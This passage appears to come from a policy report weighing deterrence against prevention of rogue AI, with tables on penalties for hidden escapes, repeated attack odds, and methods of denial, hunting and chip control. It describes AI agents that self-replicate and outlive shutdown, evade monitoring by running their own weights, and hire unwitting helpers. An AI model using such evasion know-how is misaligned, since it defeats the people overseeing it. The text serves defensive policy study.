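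How lawmakers set penalties could decide which effect is stronger. Suppose a company can spend 4 on precautions that cut the chance of an AI escaping from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If an AI escapes, the company can admit or hide it, and outsiders discover 30 per cent of hidden escapes.

| Penalty for an escape it admits | Penalty for an escape it hid | Expected penalty for hiding | What the company does | What the precautions save it |
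|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | Hides the escape | 2.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | Admits it | 1.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 120 | Admits it | 8 |

If the penalty is the same whether the company reports an escape or hides it, the company hides it. It also skips the precautions, because they cost 4 and save only 2.4. A lower penalty for reporting leads the company to report, but makes precautions even less worthwhile. Only a much heavier penalty for hiding an escape gives the company reason both to take precautions and to report. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 per cent, the penalty for hiding would need to exceed about 167 instead of 333.

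Penalties on this scale may bankrupt a company, and no court can impose them on a major power. For states, Levi's offer of cooperation is probably the better choice, since early warning of an escaped AI is more useful than a threat that few would believe. MAIM discourages such warnings, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide both its AI projects and their accidents.

### Unwitting hosts and paid helpers

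Threats can at most make hosts check for an AI they don't know they are hosting, and checking is expensive for someone with little at stake. Suppose a small office is warned that there is a 5 per cent chance the AI is on its computers, and wiping them would cost $2,000. Even if the authorities were certain to find any AI it left running, the office would save money on average by ignoring the warning unless the fine exceeded $40,000. A fine that large would ruin some businesses and might lead others to destroy evidence before the police arrived. If the government paid for the wiping instead, 10,000 such offices would cost it $20 million, far less than the billions of dollars the blackout cost.

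Cloud companies rent out machines for profit and can see unusual traffic and suspicious payments, so it would be reasonable to penalize them for ignoring a warning. But a company that had to pay for every attack launched from its servers, however careful it had been, would have less reason to volunteer its logs.

Paid helpers choose to take part, so threats can deter them directly. Suppose the blackout AI offers someone $2,000 to collect a drive and connect it to a server. If he sees a 5 per cent chance of arrest and would need at least $100,000 to accept being arrested, the job has an expected cost of $5,000 and he refuses. The AI could offer $6,000, or find someone less worried about the police. Trager and Zagorcheva note that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only when it is short of people willing to replace them. An AI that can advertise on the internet would rarely be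 short of people for simple errands, so the threat mainly raises what it has to pay.

Governments could also offer helpers a large reward and immunity from prosecution for reporting the AI, which would make every person it hired a risk. If each of ten helpers had an independent 10 per cent chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one would is about 65 per cent. The offer depends on helpers realising whom they work for. A courier who thinks he is delivering spare parts for an ordinary company has nothing to report, so governments would have to publish the signs to look for, which the AI could also read and use to avoid detection.

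## Whether prevention has to replace deterrence

Threatening makers, hosts and helpers works least well against an AI that runs a free model on hacked computers and hires almost nobody. After the blackout, the head of government who asked whom to threaten might decide against threats and spend the money on preventing the next attack.

### The argument for replacement

The case for giving up on retaliation has four premises:

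1. A rogue AI has little to lose that it could not replace.
2. Investigators trace its attacks slowly, or with too much doubt to act on.
3. The AI has reason to disbelieve the threat, or to expect destruction even if it holds back.
4. Attempts are cheap, so an AI that fails can try again.

If all four are true, incumbents cannot rely on punishment. They have to make attacks fail, find rogue AIs before they strike, or keep them from arising.

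Generous and colleagues come closest to making this case. They expect retaliation to fail against a powerful rogue AI, so they ask for monitoring, more secrecy about how defenders detect malicious behaviour, and response teams with equipment already in place. They also apply a version of the fourth point to states that use AI to look for weaknesses in each other's defences. When checking an answer takes little effort, a state can make an enormous number of attempts and needs only one to work.

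The first three premises all have exceptions. The first applies most to an AI that needs only one copy of itself to survive, and least to one whose plans require dozens of accelerators.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) complicates the second premise. It describes agents that copy themselves and keep running after the organisation that deployed them believes it has shut them down. Outsiders, including the victim, could still attribute the agents' actions to that organisation, but nobody would have the authority to shut down every copy, so the victim could do little to the agents.

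Punishment can deter a rogue AI only if the AI has something to lose, its attacks can be traced to it, and the threat is believable. An AI with a great deal to lose still has almost nothing to fear if nobody can trace its attacks. A threat to wipe the AI's copies is believable because carrying it out protects incumbents. But incumbents might wipe the copies even if the AI never attacks, and that possibility gives the AI less reason to hold back.

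### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt to cause a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of success and nobody punishes the failures. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If each attempt costs a few thousand dollars in computing, as the blackout did, 100 attempts cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the attempts are independent. If 100 copies try the same trick on the same software, they will probably all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays near 1 per cent. The AI has to vary its methods or its targets to do much better.

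The calculation also assumes that defenders learn nothing from failed attempts. But each failure leaves logs, and copies of one model may share a flaw that lets investigators find them all. The table shows what happens if each failed attempt has some chance of leading investigators to every copy and ending the campaign.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes every copy | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
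|---|---|
| 0 | 63 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |

Even a small risk of exposure protects defenders a good deal, but only if somebody investigates failed attacks. Nobody identified the agents that probed Hugging Face in May 2026 until after the break-in in July. An AI with a copy on a disconnected drive could also start again after exposure, though it would have lost time and its other copies.

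Finally, the AI has to think each attempt worth making. In the blackout example, success brings a gain of 100 and each attempt a loss of 1. At a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected gain only equals the loss, so the AI has no reason to try. At those odds, the fourth premise holds only if the AI values success at more than 100 or loses less than 1 per attempt. If success is worth 1,000 to the AI, each attempt has an expected net gain of 9, and the AI has a reason to keep trying for as long as the odds don't change.

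### Three substitutes for punishment

The alternatives to punishment differ most in what incumbents have to know before they can use them.

| Approach | What incumbents must know | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Where they are vulnerable | Work at every vulnerable site | The attacker finds a site or a field that they neglected |
| Hunting | Where the AI is running | Lost privacy and false alarms | The AI looks like an ordinary customer, or runs where nobody is watching |
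| Control of origin | Who is building powerful AI, and who has the chips | Delay and inspection for every developer | The weights are already public, or the AI escapes from an approved laboratory |

### Making attacks fail

Denial, or making attacks fail, works without identifying the attacker. A large current example is the switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It protects a network whether the attacker is a foreign spy, a criminal or an AI. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years for US federal systems.

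Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that denial might work even against an AI far cleverer than people, because the AI would still be bound by the limits of physics and computation. In their example, two people exchange a message that the AI wants to read, and they add protections as the AI is assumed to be stronger. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment to stop radio signals leaking out, and adopt post-quantum encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, which no amount of computing can break.

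The AI might then try to persuade a person to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to agree. If the AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one person, and each person decides independently, its chance of persuading three is 0.8 per cent. Each person who refuses is also a witness, so every failed attempt makes the AI more likely to be exposed.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis that still needs testing. Protecting a grid is much harder than protecting one message, because thousands of engineers need access every day and tired staff share passwords. Disconnecting a system from the internet is a standard safeguard, but Stuxnet still reached the Iranian centrifuges, probably on a portable drive. Rebuilding thousands of substations would also take years, while AI abilities change within months.

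An attacker can also choose where to strike, so strong defences in nine fields, such as power, water and disease control, don't help if the AI can get what it wants through a tenth. A country with a 95 per cent chance of defending each of the ten has only about a 60 per cent chance of defending them all.

This argument is sound, but it applies fully only where success in one field would be enough. The blackout killed people and cost billions, but it did not give the AI control of anything, and a government could recover and close the gap. Biology is more worrying, because a pathogen spreads by itself after release and vaccinating people takes time. That is a reason to spend first on the fields where a single failure would be hardest to reverse.

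RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy along these lines in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win a race to AGI or slow progress towards it. Their proposal is inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy is aimed at hostile states, but much of the preparation would also help against a rogue AI, since spare transformers restore power no matter who destroyed the old ones.

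Prevention is politically difficult to fund because, as Generous and colleagues observe, governments have long been reluctant to spend on protection against threats that may never appear. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive AI strategy, which gives finance ministers another reason to pay for it.

### Finding the AI before it strikes

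Hunting requires incumbents to detect an AI that has not yet done anything conspicuous. The closest thing to a working example of this is the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use, so researchers should also look outside the laboratory for AIs covertly pursuing their own goals. The observatory does this by searching conversations with AI systems that users post online.

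The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. In these incidents, AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or did harm. Part of the rise may reflect more users and more interest in reporting. The method also depends on a user noticing something odd, and the blackout AI has no user.

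In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked 14 specialists, including security engineers and people who track nuclear proliferation, how outsiders might detect an AI beyond human control. They concluded that the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them each time it reasons. Monitoring this traffic would catch an AI that used a commercial model through a stolen account, but not one that ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on rented accelerators, because it would send no such traffic.

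They also rate the chance of spotting an AI that is copying itself as low from public information and high if regulators can see companies' private data. They say a loss of control can't be detected in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone. A security engineer told them that years of effort to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded". Security teams have done better with signatures of known threats, which help more against a particular AI's second attack than its first.

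Some signatures of a rogue AI might be known before an attack. One of the specialists expected that a rogue agent would patch the vulnerability it had used to get in, to keep other intruders out. Generous and colleagues suggest studying rogue AIs on a computer with no outside connection, which could reveal more signatures.

Cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they run, but this would reduce customers' privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. It also argues that companies probably could not legally or profitably monitor the content of customers' work on the scale required. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can evade the checks by splitting the work among several providers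 or countries.

Because rogue AIs are rare, even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a cloud industry's ten million customers are rogue AIs, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the other customers. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Having a person check each alarm would be affordable, but cutting off every flagged customer would shut down thousands of innocent firms for a day or more.

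The incumbents' hunter AI would also have to obey the law, which would put it at a disadvantage against a rogue AI that doesn't. A security company's AI could clean only its clients' machines. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stop at the border, and an army's AI that crossed the border might start a war. The rogue AI could break into computers anywhere, steal money and use it to hire people.

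Incumbents have advantages too, including whole data centres, the cooperation of banks and the power to change the law. In April 2021 the FBI, with a US court's permission, removed hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. Hunting the blackout AI in the same way would require similar permission in a dozen countries.

### Keeping rogue AIs from arising

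Controlling the origin of a rogue AI requires authority over the companies that develop AI and the chips they use. The American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the largest current example of control over chips, although Washington imposed them mainly for military reasons. They have cost chip makers sales, and smugglers have got around some of them.

Authorities could build on records that already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud companies record, for billing, which chips a customer uses and for how long. They could warn a regulator when a customer's total neared a limit, without reading the customer's data. Detecting secret training from a building's electricity use is less certain, since nobody has published how often that method raises false alarms.

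A developer might try to escape such limits by spreading its training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under one proposed set of limits. Spending on that scale leaves records that financial investigators can trace, and they already catch people who split payments to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. As a precedent for checks between states, the paper cites the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year.

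The $441 million is the cost of hiding a new model, but the blackout AI needs only a copy of an old one. No authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Generous and colleagues add that the United States cannot control what foreign developers release, and that safeguards built into models are known to be brittle. Licensing would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in either, because those agents came from a well-known company running an approved test. Control of origin is therefore mostly a way to limit how capable the next rogue AI will be.

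### Surveillance and striking first

Surveillance meant to prevent attacks could become more harmful than the blackouts it prevents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that if technology keeps putting catastrophic power within many people's reach, governments should consider monitoring everyone in real time. An essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, as he calls the idea, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

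That reply is weaker for AI, since one hostile model can run as 500 copies that all have the same goal. But incumbents can also use narrower surveillance, monitoring accelerators in data centres instead of people. This works only while a dangerous model needs dozens of accelerators. Once such a model can run on a gaming card, incumbents would have to monitor hardware in people's homes.

Prevention across borders is more dangerous still. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on states being ready to sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the projects became hard to hack or sabotage, states would have only missiles left, and using them would risk nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's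 territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence would be good enough to show when to attack, and expects each side to search the other's projects for signs of danger with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

Mazarr assumes that AI will improve in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one side total dominance. A sudden leap would give a rival a stronger motive to strike but no better intelligence to act on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce that motive by reassuring rivals that it would not use an AI lead to dominate them. It presents this as one option to weigh against others.

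The United States tried replacing deterrence with prevention in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It doubted that deterrence would work on terrorists and reserved the right to strike first. International custom had long accepted pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is about to strike, but the new strategy extended this to threats that might develop later. According to *Hitting First* (2020), the change raised worries about alliances, the quality of intelligence and the use of resources. Some critics still call it reckless, while others see it as a timely update of the right to self-defence.

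In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because it believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles. *What is the Future of Striking First in U.S. National Security Strategy?* (Morgan, Castillo and Mueller, 2006) predicted that the new emphasis on striking first would not greatly change how America used its military power. Mueller is also one of the two analysts behind the Rideout strategy, which emphasizes resilience instead of the pre-emption emphasized in the 2002 U.S. National Security Strategy.

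Officials could easily repeat the mistake over Iraq with a hidden AI. Investigators should expect to find nothing if the AI isn't there, but also if it is good at hiding. Officials who already believe in it may take an empty search as proof of its skill. The harm from such a mistake depends on the target. Wrongly wiping a rented server destroys a customer's work, for which a government can compensate them, but wrongly bombing a foreign data centre could start a war. The record of 2002 is therefore a strong argument against strikes on other states and a fairly weak one against searching computers at home.

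### What threats still add

Threatening punishment is more useful once defences have made an attack less likely to succeed. The blackout AI has 40 to lose and faces a one in four chance that incumbents trace the attack and retaliate. It would give up once defences cut its chance of success to 11 per cent, whereas without the threat they would have to cut it to 1 per cent. Incumbents would probably trace a smaller share of failed attempts than of successful ones, since failures do less damage and attract less attention. If the chance of tracing and retaliation were only 5 per cent, the AI would expect to lose 2 instead of 10. Defences would then have to cut its chance of success to 3 per cent, which is still three times what they could allow without the threat.

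Incumbents could also make retaliation more certain by automating it, since an AI would have no reason to doubt a response that nobody has to order. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, to cut off AI systems that get out of control. But he intends them for accidents. Against a hostile AI, he prefers steps that people authorise one at a time, because the AI would adapt. It might, for instance, trip the breakers on purpose so that the defenders' own safeguards cause the blackout.

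The other reason to keep threatening retaliation is that a rogue AI is not the only possible attacker. A government that announced it had given up on retaliation would also be telling hostile states that they could attack and blame an AI. Mazarr puts resilience at the centre of his plan but still wants the United States to keep many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker expects to escape punishment. He also wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, since a threat needs to come with an assurance that the other side will be left alone if it complies.

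His plan shows that the parts of such a mix can conflict. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from a first strike, but data centres hidden from a rival are also hard for inspectors to find, and an escaped AI might be running in one of them.

Secrecy causes a similar conflict, because hunters do better if they keep their methods secret, whereas a threat has to be public to deter anyone. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI on public descriptions of how defenders detect malicious behaviour, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans.
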